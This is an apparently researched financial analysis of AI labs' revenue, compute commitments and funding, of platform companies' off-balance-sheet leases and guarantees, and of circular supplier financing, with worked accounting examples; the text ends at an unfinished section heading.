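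OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told *Fortune*. That would cover three years of losses at the rate it expects for 2027, so it is in no immediate danger of running out. The greater concern is that its sales may have stopped growing. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that annualised revenue from its business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

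Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, but OpenAI's plans leave little room for growth to stall. It expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. To reach the 2027 figure, its sales that year would have to average more than double the present rate.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the latter six months and that it spent $482 million on capital projects, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Capital spending was low because other companies own nearly all the data centres and chips that Anthropic uses.

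Anthropic updated its filing on 2 November with third-quarter results. Revenue was $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of computing power bought on short contracts. Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic still took in $2.6 billion more cash than it paid out, according to 杨.

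Anthropic also has much more cash than it did a few months ago. It received $91.6 billion from its public share sale in November and $26.0 billion from seven chip and cloud companies that bought shares at the same price, both before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Tully puts its earlier cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, so it should now have about $240 billion. By the slightly wider count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the sale and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money, less than OpenAI now burns in a quarter.

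### Two ways to count a sale

Both labs sell some of their models through cloud companies, but they report these sales differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $30. A lab that counts the full sale reports $100 of revenue and $30 of costs, while a lab that counts only its share reports $70 of revenue. Either way, the lab has the same profit and the same cash to pay its suppliers.

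Dina reports that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Under American accounting rules, the treatment depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls the service reports the whole price as revenue, while a company that supplies another seller reports only what that seller pays it. Two labs with similar businesses can therefore report different revenue if their contracts divide control differently.

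In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. If the same difference held throughout the third quarter, counting partner sales in full would add about $5 billion to OpenAI's revenue and cut Anthropic's lead from $7 billion to about $2 billion, but it would not shrink the gap between their losses.

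| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Partner sales | share only, for some partners | in full |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash | about $130 billion in December | about $240 billion after the share sale |
| Commitments, mostly for computing power | about $750 billion to 2030 | $895 billion, nearly half of it by the end of 2030 |

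### How much growth the commitments require

Anthropic had $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the time of the November filing, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, so without further growth it would not cover these payments.

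Nearly half of the total falls due by the end of 2030. If that means about $440 billion, Anthropic must pay roughly $370 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, an average of $114 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was about twice what it spent on computing power. To keep that ratio, it would need yearly revenue of $228 billion by about the middle of 2029, the midpoint of the period.

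The estimate of OpenAI's commitments is rougher. Earlier in 2026, according to 杨, the company expected its agreements for computing power to cost about $750 billion through 2030. Its forecasts of revenue and cash burn imply total payments of $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Even if all of that went on computing power, $525 billion would remain for 2028 through 2030, an average of $175 billion a year.

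The table shows how many years of steady growth each lab would need for its revenue to match these payments, and to reach twice that amount. Anthropic starts from annual revenue of $68 billion and OpenAI from $50 billion.

| Growth in revenue per year | Anthropic matches $114 billion | Anthropic reaches $228 billion | OpenAI matches $175 billion | OpenAI reaches $350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
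| 100% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 8.7 |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 60% a year to reach twice its payments by the middle of 2029, and OpenAI's would have to more than double every year. Both have grown faster than that recently, but from a much smaller base. The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat stronger than it is, because part of its revenue belongs to its cloud partners. It also assumes that neither lab signs any more contracts, though both would probably need more computing power if they grew this fast.

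OpenAI does not expect its revenue to cover its costs by then. In September, it forecast that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. It now expects to burn $85 billion of that in the first two years, leaving $193 billion for the last three. It would have about $90 billion of its present cash left after 2027, so it would need to raise roughly $100 billion more by 2030, even if everything went to plan.

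### Which promises are firm

Anthropic's contractual commitments total $895 billion, but about $213.8 billion of that comes from agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions before they start. The remaining commitments, about $682 billion, look firm.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which owns large data centres for its own AI models, shows how much cancellation terms matter. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Payments from October 2026 would total $40 billion. But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying less than $4 billion. SpaceX could take the capacity back just as quickly, which would be a problem for Anthropic if its customers still needed it.

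Most of the other large contracts are much stricter. Tully counts $630 billion in seven agreements for cloud services and equipment in the October version of the filing, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable. Anthropic must pay for this capacity whether or not it uses it, an arrangement known as take-or-pay.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that by June customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That would cover less than two months of the payments Anthropic must make in the next year. Anthropic warns in the filing that it must "expand revenue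 rapidly" to meet its commitments, and it has begun to offer lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

The same mismatch threatens profits if prices fall. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. If competition had forced it to charge 30% less for the same usage, its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, and the amount left after computing costs would have fallen from $6 billion to $2.5 billion.

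OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its $750 billion is firm. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The newer total is just over half as large but covers a shorter period. Spread evenly, the old total came to $175 billion a year and the new one comes to about $150 billion, so the yearly amount has fallen much less than the total.

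Anthropic's commitments have grown greatly. In November 2025, one of its largest announced deals was a promise to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Estimates of its total commitments based on the October filing ranged from $630 billion (Tully) to as much as $750 billion (Kahn), and the November total was higher. These three figures cover different sets of contracts, so the differences between them do not mean that Anthropic signed $265 billion of new deals in a week.

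### How a company without profits borrows

An AI lab cannot easily borrow against its own income, for the reasons in the previous section. Lenders will still provide money if they can share in the lab's success or rely on something other than its profits.

Convertible debt is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so the lender earns far more than interest if the company thrives and keeps a lender's claim if it fails. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and these are now converting into non-voting preferred shares, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that it can draw on in stages as Amazon delivers computing power.

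Anthropic reported a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 because of its convertible notes, although its operations were bringing in cash. Suppose a lender can exchange a company's $1 billion note for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the lender's claim is worth $9 billion, and the company must record an $8 billion loss. The company has paid nothing, and the debt disappears once the lender takes the shares. Lenders can therefore disregard most of Anthropic's loss.

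A lab can also use chips and buildings that others have borrowed to buy. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would own a company that builds data centres and leases them to Anthropic on long contracts.

The roughly $35 billion of debt behind Anthropic's Google chips is split into safer senior notes and riskier junior notes. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gave the reported terms as $31 billion senior and $4.5 billion junior. The junior notes would absorb the first losses, up to about 13% of the debt. Broadcom was to support the senior notes with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the shortfall if the chips are worth less than an agreed sum. A buyer of the senior notes therefore needs to judge Broadcom's credit at least as carefully as Anthropic's.

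Specialist cloud companies more often offer a customer's contract as security. A cloud company sets up a subsidiary, which buys chips and signs a contract to rent them to a large customer. The customer's payments go first to the lenders, and the cloud company keeps what is left. Such a loan can be much safer than lending to the cloud company itself, because a customer like Microsoft is unlikely to stop paying, though lenders still depend on the cloud company to keep the chips running.

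### CoreWeave

CoreWeave built its business on such loans. One of the largest was a $7.5 billion facility from lenders led by Blackstone and the investment firm Magnetar. By the end of 2025 the company owed about $21 billion, according to its annual accounts. Its interest bill for the year was about $1.2 billion, nearly a quarter of its revenue of about $5.1 billion.

CoreWeave roughly broke even before interest in 2025. Its EBITDA of about $3 billion was two and a half times its interest expense, but depreciation of its chips offset almost all of those earnings. Interest therefore accounted for nearly all of its net loss of about $1.2 billion. A company in this position can pay its lenders while its chips are new, but it needs to raise more money to replace them.

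Rating agencies rated CoreWeave below investment grade when it first sold unsecured bonds to the public in 2025. Holders of those bonds rank behind lenders with first claim on its chips and contracts, which helps explain why the 9.6% bonds now yield about 15%. If CoreWeave had to replace $5 billion of debt at that yield, its interest bill would rise by $270 million a year, more than a fifth of what it paid in 2025.

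CoreWeave has tried to depend less on Microsoft, which supplied two-thirds of its revenue in 2025. By September 2025 OpenAI had signed contracts with it worth up to $22.4 billion. The contracts reduce that dependence, but OpenAI is financially much weaker than Microsoft. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% in a day when reports of OpenAI's flat sales appeared on 4 December 2026, Forlini reported, though turmoil at Nvidia was also pushing down technology stocks.

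Schmedders notes that Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032. This would help CoreWeave if one customer left, but, like Broadcom's support for Anthropic, it would be least reliable in a general downturn.

### If a lab cannot pay

A lab that runs short of cash would first try to sell more shares. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest fundraising. At that valuation, it could raise $100 billion by giving new investors about 7% of the company. If its value had fallen by 80% to $250 billion, raising the same sum would mean giving them about 29%. That would be painful for existing owners, but better than losing everything. Lenders and suppliers would have reason to welcome the new money.

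A lab may be unable to raise new equity when it most needs it. Forlini reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. Anthropic's successful share sale, and the 45% rise in its share price since, suggest that investors will still fund a lab with small losses, though they may be slower to fund one with large losses and flat sales.

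The lab would next try to renegotiate. A cloud company that has filled a building with chips for OpenAI would usually accept a lower price or a later start rather than leave the building empty. Suppliers might also accept shares as payment. But a specialist cloud company with its own loan payments to make could not wait nearly as long as Amazon, so the lab's creditors would not all agree to a delay.

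A platform company might also take over the lab for its models, staff and customers. It could afford to honour some of the lab's contracts but would have little reason to take on all of them. It could instead wait for the lab to fail and buy the parts it wanted in bankruptcy, though it would risk losing the staff in the meantime.

In an American bankruptcy the lab could reject contracts it no longer wanted, leaving its suppliers with claims for damages that are usually unsecured. A landlord's claim for future rent is limited to one year's rent or, if greater, 15% of the remaining lease, up to three years' rent. If a lab rejected a data-centre lease with 12 years left at $200 million a year, the landlord would lose $2.4 billion of promised rent but could claim only about $360 million, and might recover a fraction of that. If the landlord had borrowed $1.5 billion against the lease, its lenders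 would depend on finding another tenant.

Lenders seldom say publicly which of these outcomes they expect, but their terms give some indication. They have asked Google and Broadcom to back Anthropic's payments, which suggests that they do not want to rely on the lab's promise alone. They charge CoreWeave enough to show that they consider default a real possibility. At the labs, shareholders would most likely put in more money first, then suppliers would accept worse terms, and default would be a last resort. Anthropic has enough cash to put off all three for several years. OpenAI will probably need new investors before the end of the decade, and the lenders who financed its data centres are relying on it to find them.

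## How much the platform companies owe beyond their reported debt

Platform companies' reported debt greatly understates what they have promised landlords, suppliers and lenders, because most of those promises do not appear as debt in their accounts. The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of such obligations at seven large technology companies, several times what those companies have borrowed. They are unlikely ever to pay that much beyond their ordinary spending.

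### How a project vehicle borrows in a platform company's place

If a platform company borrows $10 billion to build a campus, its accounts show $10 billion of new debt. It can get the use of much the same campus without that debt if a project vehicle borrows the money instead. BIS economists described the usual arrangement in March 2026. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The platform company and an investment fund set up a new company to own the campus. The fund puts in $800 million for 80% of the shares, and the platform company puts in $200 million for 20%.
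2. The new company sells $9 billion of bonds to insurers and private credit funds at 6.5% interest. It must repay them in equal instalments over 20 years, which come to $817 million a year.
3. The platform company signs a lease. From the day the campus opens, it will pay $915 million a year after running costs, or $1.12 for every $1 due to the bondholders. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the same margin for Meta's Hyperion campus.
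4. If the lease is short, the platform company also guarantees a minimum value for the buildings, so that the bondholders can recover their money if it leaves.

The owners share the remaining $98 million a year, a return of nearly 10% on their $1 billion. During construction, the platform company's accounts show a $200 million investment, and the $9 billion debt appears only in the vehicle's accounts, which few outsiders see.

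The BIS economists say the platform company has in effect swapped upfront construction spending for operating costs over many years. They call this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt but sit mostly outside company balance sheets. In some deals the platform company commits to buy electricity or computing capacity instead of renting a building. Banks often give the vehicle a funding line, so trouble at the vehicle can also affect them.

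Such a deal can transfer some risk to the investors. If the platform company leaves when a short lease ends and the campus sells for slightly more than the guaranteed value, the investors bear any loss. The amount of risk transferred depends on the length of the lease and the size of the guarantee.

### Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana

Meta had already started building Hyperion when it announced in October 2025 that Blue Owl's funds would take 80% of the project. Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion, and Meta took out about $3 billion in cash.

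Beignet, Blue Owl's vehicle for the deal, pays 6.58% interest on $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049. At the time, Meta was paying about 5.5% on its own 20-year bonds. Meta will indirectly pay the difference, nearly $300 million a year, through its rent. In return, it keeps the debt off its balance sheet and gains the right to leave the lease.

Meta will rent the whole campus once it opens, but it can end the lease every four years. Few lenders would accept a four-year lease as security for a 24-year bond, so Meta also provided a residual value guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operation, up to a cap. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cap at $28 billion, slightly more than Beignet borrowed. S&P rated the bonds A+ when Beignet sold them, one step below Meta's own rating.

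Meta does not count the $27 billion as its debt. Under American accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could gain or lose significantly from it. Meta could clearly lose a great deal, but it concluded that it does not direct those activities, even though it is the only tenant and manages the construction. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted this conclusion but listed it among the hardest matters to audit.

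The lease adds nothing to Meta's liabilities until the campus opens. After that, Meta must record the rent only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay. It has recorded nothing for the guarantee either, because it considers payments "not probable".

### What the central banks counted

The Federal Reserve's November report has a section on such arrangements, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", which covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg notes that the previous five editions had no such section. The Fed's staff found that these companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and had more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

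Cape Fear Advisors, which publishes research on company filings, recalculated the total from the seven companies' accounts for dates close to the end of June 2026. Its figure was $3.18 trillion, slightly more than the $3.07 trillion it read off the Fed's chart.

| Kind of promise | Total for the seven | Largest single amount | When the company has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion | After the landlord hands over the building |
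| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion | As suppliers deliver goods or provide capacity |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion | If a borrower or tenant defaults, or an asset is worth less than promised |

The rebuilt total of $3 trillion may be a little low, because Alphabet alone reported $811 billion of future purchases in June. Guarantees make up only about 4% of the total, or about 7% if the count includes a guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia gave in August. The great majority is rent and orders for things the companies expect to use or resell.

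*No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) counted $821 billion of leases that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had signed but not started, using filings available in July. By late November the total was about $1.3 trillion, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026). Paying $1.3 trillion evenly over 15 years would cost the five companies about $87 billion a year, or roughly 11% of the operating cash flow that the St. Louis Fed found for companies building data centres. The same calculation gave 6% for the $675 billion of leases in Hepp's reassuring analysis.

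The Bank of England estimates the platform companies' total at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This includes the debt they have already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Like the Fed, the Bank was measuring the companies' potential exposure, not their expected losses.

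Adding the seven companies' reported debt to the Fed's $3 trillion also gives roughly $4 trillion, but the match is partly a coincidence. The Fed's list includes the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia, and Nvidia alone has $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts. If the Bank left out the chipmakers, it must have counted more for the other companies, perhaps because it used later accounts and included the backup facilities.

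### When reported debt passed $800 billion

Accounts of the Fed's findings also differ on how much the seven companies had borrowed. EconoTimes wrote that their balance-sheet debt had exceeded $800 billion through the second quarter of 2026, but Barr said in his Milan speech, which Lichtenberg quotes, that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end".

Barr is probably right. Leung found about $430 billion of borrowing at five of the seven companies, mostly from their spring accounts. Broadcom owed about $65 billion at the end of its 2025 financial year and Nvidia owed less than $10 billion, which brings the total to around $505 billion. To pass $800 billion by the end of June, the companies would have had to borrow almost $300 billion in about three months. Meta, one of the heavier borrowers, added $25 billion in six months. The Fed's chart runs to the second quarter, and EconoTimes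 may have attached that date to a forecast for December.

The earlier date is possible only if the Fed counts more than bonds and loans, for example leases that have already started. Even Barr's forecast implies very heavy borrowing in the second half of the year, so the Fed may well use a wider definition of debt than Leung did.

Confusion about definitions also produced alarming headlines over the summer. In July, Nikkei reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had about $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities, against $1.35 trillion of reported debt. According to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*, these liabilities had grown eightfold in around four years. Morales (2026), in *AI tech companies have 'hidden debt' worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, described them as obligations in footnotes that become payable once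 the data centres start operating.

Leung, who writes for the financial software company Finterm, reproduced the $1.65 trillion by adding $821 billion of leases to $829 billion of purchase and construction commitments. But he found only $430 billion of debt, compared with Nikkei's $1.35 trillion. That gap is too wide for a difference in dates to explain, and Nikkei probably included other liabilities, such as unpaid bills. The $1.65 trillion is 1.2 times the companies' debt by Nikkei's figures and nearly four times by Leung's.

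He rightly objects to calling these commitments debt, but he also warns that they are binding contracts. The companies disclosed them in public filings, and the payments fall due over periods of one to 30 years. Adding Alphabet's second-quarter filing raised the total to $2.14 trillion.

### What a long lease is worth today

A payment due in the future costs a company less than the same payment due now, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 6%, $1 due in a year is worth about 94 cents today, and $1 due in 15 years is worth about 42 cents. The Fed's totals don't discount future payments this way, which is one reason its staff call the totals "not directly comparable" with debt.

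Suppose a platform company agrees to pay $2 billion a year for 15 years. The rent totals $30 billion, and a count like the Fed's would include all of it. If the company pays at the end of each year, the value today at 6% is

2 × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) / 0.06 ≈ $19.4 billion.

A company that borrowed $19.4 billion at 6% and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over 15 years would make the same payments on the same dates as under this lease. For a lender judging how much the lessee can afford, $19.4 billion is therefore the better measure of the lease.

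Now suppose the company can leave after four years at no cost. It is then committed to only $8 billion of rent, worth about $6.9 billion today. The building and the yearly rent are the same, but the binding obligation is almost two-thirds smaller. An outsider who knows the total rent but not the exit terms could misjudge that obligation by a factor of nearly three.

The same calculation reduces the five companies' $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet started to about $840 billion, assuming an average term of 15 years and no early exits. The true figure is lower because many of the buildings will not open for a year or more, and a two-year wait takes another 11% off a lease's value. Even so, the leases would add far more to these companies' obligations than all the borrowing Leung found.

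### What a guarantee adds back

Lenders financing the building with the four-year lease could lose a lot of money if the tenant left, so they ask for a guarantee. Suppose the tenant guarantees that the building will be worth at least $15 billion at the end of the fourth year. The table shows how much leaving would cost the tenant, in billions of dollars.

| Sale price after four years | Payment under the guarantee | Value of that payment today | Value today including four years' rent |
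|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| 0 | 15 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

A tenant that leaves pays nothing beyond the rent it has already paid if the building has held its value, but if the building is worthless, the tenant will have spent almost as much as if it had signed for the full 15 years. The guarantee costs the most when the tenant is most likely to leave, because a platform company would give up a large campus mainly if demand for AI computing had disappointed, and other companies would then pay little for the campus.

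Cape Fear Advisors makes a related point about Hyperion. The Fed's total includes both Meta's rent and its guarantee on the same buildings. Meta could owe four years of rent and then a payment under the guarantee, so including both isn't necessarily double counting, though it looks like it. Meta's own estimate of its maximum exposure also adds the two together.

The example also helps to explain how Meta can say both that it is not certain to renew the lease and that it will probably not have to pay under the guarantee. Suppose the tenant has a 60% chance of staying for all 15 years, a 25% chance of leaving when the building is worth at least $15 billion, and a 15% chance of leaving when it is worth $5 billion. A 60% chance is less than reasonable certainty, so the tenant records only four years of rent. A 15% chance is far from probable, so it records nothing for the guarantee. Both judgements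 are defensible, and together they give a recorded liability of $6.9 billion. The average cost of the three outcomes, weighted by probability, is about $15.6 billion, more than twice as much.

The strongest reason to take the off-balance-sheet figures seriously is that a company's accounts can follow every US rule and still leave out more than half of what it should expect to pay. Those rules are based on whether each payment is likely rather than on the average amount the company would pay. International accounting standards, which most European companies use, come closer to the average because a tenant must record what it expects to pay under a residual value guarantee.

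### Why orders for chips and power are not loans

Purchase contracts make up about 60% of the total that Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed. They also differ from debt because the buyer receives something when it pays, whereas a borrower has already spent the money it owes. A company that orders $10 billion of chips usually owes nothing if the supplier fails to deliver. If weaker AI demand has cut the chips' value to $4 billion by the time the company pays, it loses $6 billion, not the full $10 billion.

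Some of these contracts also cover ordinary running costs, such as Alphabet's electricity and video rights. The Fed's method can count one chip twice. If Alphabet orders a processor from Broadcom, and Broadcom reserves factory capacity to make it, the total includes both contracts.

Orders are still dangerous for a company that runs short of cash, because it must pay suppliers on the agreed date whether or not the chips are earning anything. Leases and purchase contracts together are therefore a better guide to how quickly a platform company could cut its spending than to how much debt it has.

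### What companies must disclose

American rules spread this information across several notes to the accounts. Since 2019, listed companies have had to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet from the day the landlord hands over the building, valued much as in the example. They must describe large leases that have not yet started but need not record a liability for them. They must also list major purchase commitments, usually with the payments due in each of the next five years. Finally, they must disclose their maximum exposure to loss from any vehicle whose debts they keep out of their accounts, and the most they could have to pay under guarantees.

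The rules for leases changed because most leases used to appear only in footnotes. In 2005, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that all listed American companies had about $1.25 trillion of these operating leases. Five companies now have about that much in leases that have not begun, though prices have risen a good deal since 2005.

Disclosure has also become worse in one respect. Until 2021, companies had to publish a single table of their debts, leases and purchase commitments by the year payment was due. The Commission then dropped the requirement because most of the information appeared elsewhere in the accounts. Without the table, Nikkei, Leung and Cape Fear Advisors each had to assemble their totals from the notes to several companies' accounts, and readers have disputed the definitions since.

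The notes also leave out the details that matter most in a crisis. A company may report its total future rent without saying which leases it can leave early or what it would owe if it did. The maximum exposure to a vehicle shows the worst case but not its probability. Outsiders rarely see the vehicle's own accounts, so they usually cannot tell how much it has borrowed against the platform company's promise. Restoring the old table, with a column for exit rights and guarantees, would settle much of the argument with little effort.

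### How rating agencies adjust the figures

Rating agencies generally add the value of a company's leases, and any guarantees they expect it to honour, to its reported debt, and they add rent back to its earnings so that debt and earnings are comparable. They can also treat a financing vehicle's debt as the company's own if they think the company would never abandon the building that the debt financed. They include leases that have not started in their forecasts for later years.

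Company P, the hypothetical platform company, has EBITDA of $150 billion and debt of $100 billion. If it signs leases that cost $20 billion a year for 15 years, their present value of about $194 billion raises its adjusted debt to $294 billion. If its earnings before rent stay the same, its ratio of debt to EBITDA rises from 0.67 to 1.96. On S&P's usual scale, a ratio below 1.5 is minimal leverage and a ratio above 5 is very high. Company P is therefore weaker than before but still a sound borrower.

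Of the five platform companies, Microsoft had the least debt in its 2025 financial year, but it now has the largest commitments to leases that have not started. If its $329 billion of future rent on those leases falls evenly over 15 years, they are worth about $213 billion today, roughly five times its 2025 debt. Together, the debt and leases equal a little under two years of operating cash flow at the 2025 rate. Microsoft could manage that comfortably, but ranking the companies by reported debt alone makes it look far more cautious than it has been.

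Oracle cannot absorb its leases so easily. In its accounts for November 2025, it reported $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly with terms of 15 to 19 years. Spread over 17 years and discounted at 6%, the payments have a present value of about $153 billion. Adding that to the $93 billion of debt Oracle had in May 2025 gives $246 billion. This is more than ten times its EBITDA of about $24 billion, up from less than four times without the leases. The higher ratio is harsh on Oracle because it includes rent on buildings that have yet to earn anything. But to bring it down to 5, Oracle would have to double its earnings before rent, and much of the increase would have to come from OpenAI.

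## When suppliers finance their customers

OpenAI does not yet earn enough to pay Oracle, so it depends on investors, and some of those investors sell chips or computing power to OpenAI or to Oracle. With this circular financing, a supplier can lose money in several ways when one customer fails.

### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's processors, which cost $2.5 billion to make. That implies a gross margin of 75%, about what NVIDIA reported for the third quarter of 2026.

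The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and a profit of $7.5 billion before tax and other costs. It also owns $10 billion of shares in the lab. But its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion, the cost of making the chips. The money it invested came back as payment for them. The lab reports no revenue. It owns $10 billion of chips, owes nothing for them, and will record a cost each year as they lose value.

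In effect, the chipmaker has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion for a stake in the lab. If an independent investor would have paid the same price for the shares, the reported profit is fair. If the chipmaker overpaid, American accounting rules generally require it to subtract the excess from its revenue. But the fair price of a private lab's shares is hard to establish, especially when its suppliers are among its main investors.

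Suppose the chipmaker has also guaranteed $5 billion of debt on the lab's data centre and expects another $10 billion of orders from the lab next year, but the lab fails before placing them.

| The chipmaker's link to the lab | In its accounts before the failure | Worst case after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | an asset of $10 billion | a loss of $10 billion |
| Guarantee | little or nothing | a payment of $5 billion |
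| Next year's orders | nothing | $7.5 billion of expected profit that never arrives |

The chipmaker reports a loss of $15 billion, twice the profit it made on the original sale. Over the two years it has spent $2.5 billion making the chips and paid $5 billion under the guarantee, for a total cash loss of $7.5 billion. A chipmaker with large profits from other customers could survive that, but its shareholders might lose much more, because they had valued the company as if the lab's orders would continue.

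### How common these deals are

BIS economists Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) measured the practice in *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Bulletin 137, October). They started with 1,246 AI firms, from chip designers to application developers, and used PitchBook's data on equity and debt deals to find 972 investment relationships between them from 2021 to 2025. They then used a second database and their own checks to find which firms also traded with each other. They called a relationship circular if the investor and the firm it invested in had a commercial link at any time in those five years.

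Circular deals made up 16.1% of the deals between AI firms by number but 46.4% by value, so the average circular deal was about four and a half times as large as the average non-circular deal. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the firm it invested in, as in the example. In the rest, the customer financed its supplier or the two firms sold to each other.

The economists also found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms came from other AI firms. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean explainer on circular deals, uses that figure as its headline, but the figure includes investors that do no business with the firms they back. Circular deals made up 46.4% of that 55.2%, or about 26% of all the investment.

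Even a quarter probably overstates how much came from suppliers and customers, because the method counts the whole value of a deal if any AI investor has a commercial link. If a cloud company puts $1 billion into a lab's fundraising and pension funds put in $9 billion, all $10 billion counts as circular. Large fundraisings have more investors, so they are more likely to include a supplier, which may explain part of the difference in size. The five-year window is also broad. A firm that invested in a start-up in 2021 and first bought its software in 2025 counts as a circular investor, even if the two decisions were unrelated.

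The count is too low in other respects. It stops before 2026, when the largest suppliers greatly increased their investments, and it covers equity and debt deals, so a standalone guarantee would probably not appear.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed a much smaller sample of 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Investors, led by the platform companies, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt, and secured $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. The equity would pay for only about a fifth of the promised purchases, and the equity and debt together fall $450 billion short. The weaker firms must raise the rest from their own customers or new investors.

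### Why suppliers do it

A supplier often knows a young customer better than a bank does. Frost and colleagues point out that the supplier can see how intensively the customer uses its products and how fast its business is growing. If a lab runs its processors day and night and keeps asking for more, the chipmaker learns this long before a lender could see it in the lab's accounts.

The supplier also has more to gain than a lender, because it profits from the chips it sells and owns shares that may rise in value. It is therefore well suited to invest in companies that are too risky for ordinary loans.

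The chipmaker in the example risked only the $2.5 billion its chips cost to make if it had chips to spare, but it gave up $10 billion if other customers would have paid cash for them. A chipmaker that can sell everything it makes therefore has little reason to finance a customer just to raise this year's sales, though it may want to keep the customer from switching to a rival's chips. Circular deals are more suspicious when chips are plentiful and sales are slowing.

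Buyers also finance the suppliers of scarce parts. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company's suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital to do it.

The fund manager Neuberger Berman argues in *The AI Story Isn't Going in Circles* that sceptics of these deals may be missing the point. Fund managers often hold shares in the companies concerned, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The basic defence is still sound, because a deal that helps a growing customer get scarce equipment can benefit both sides.

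### Why outsiders worry

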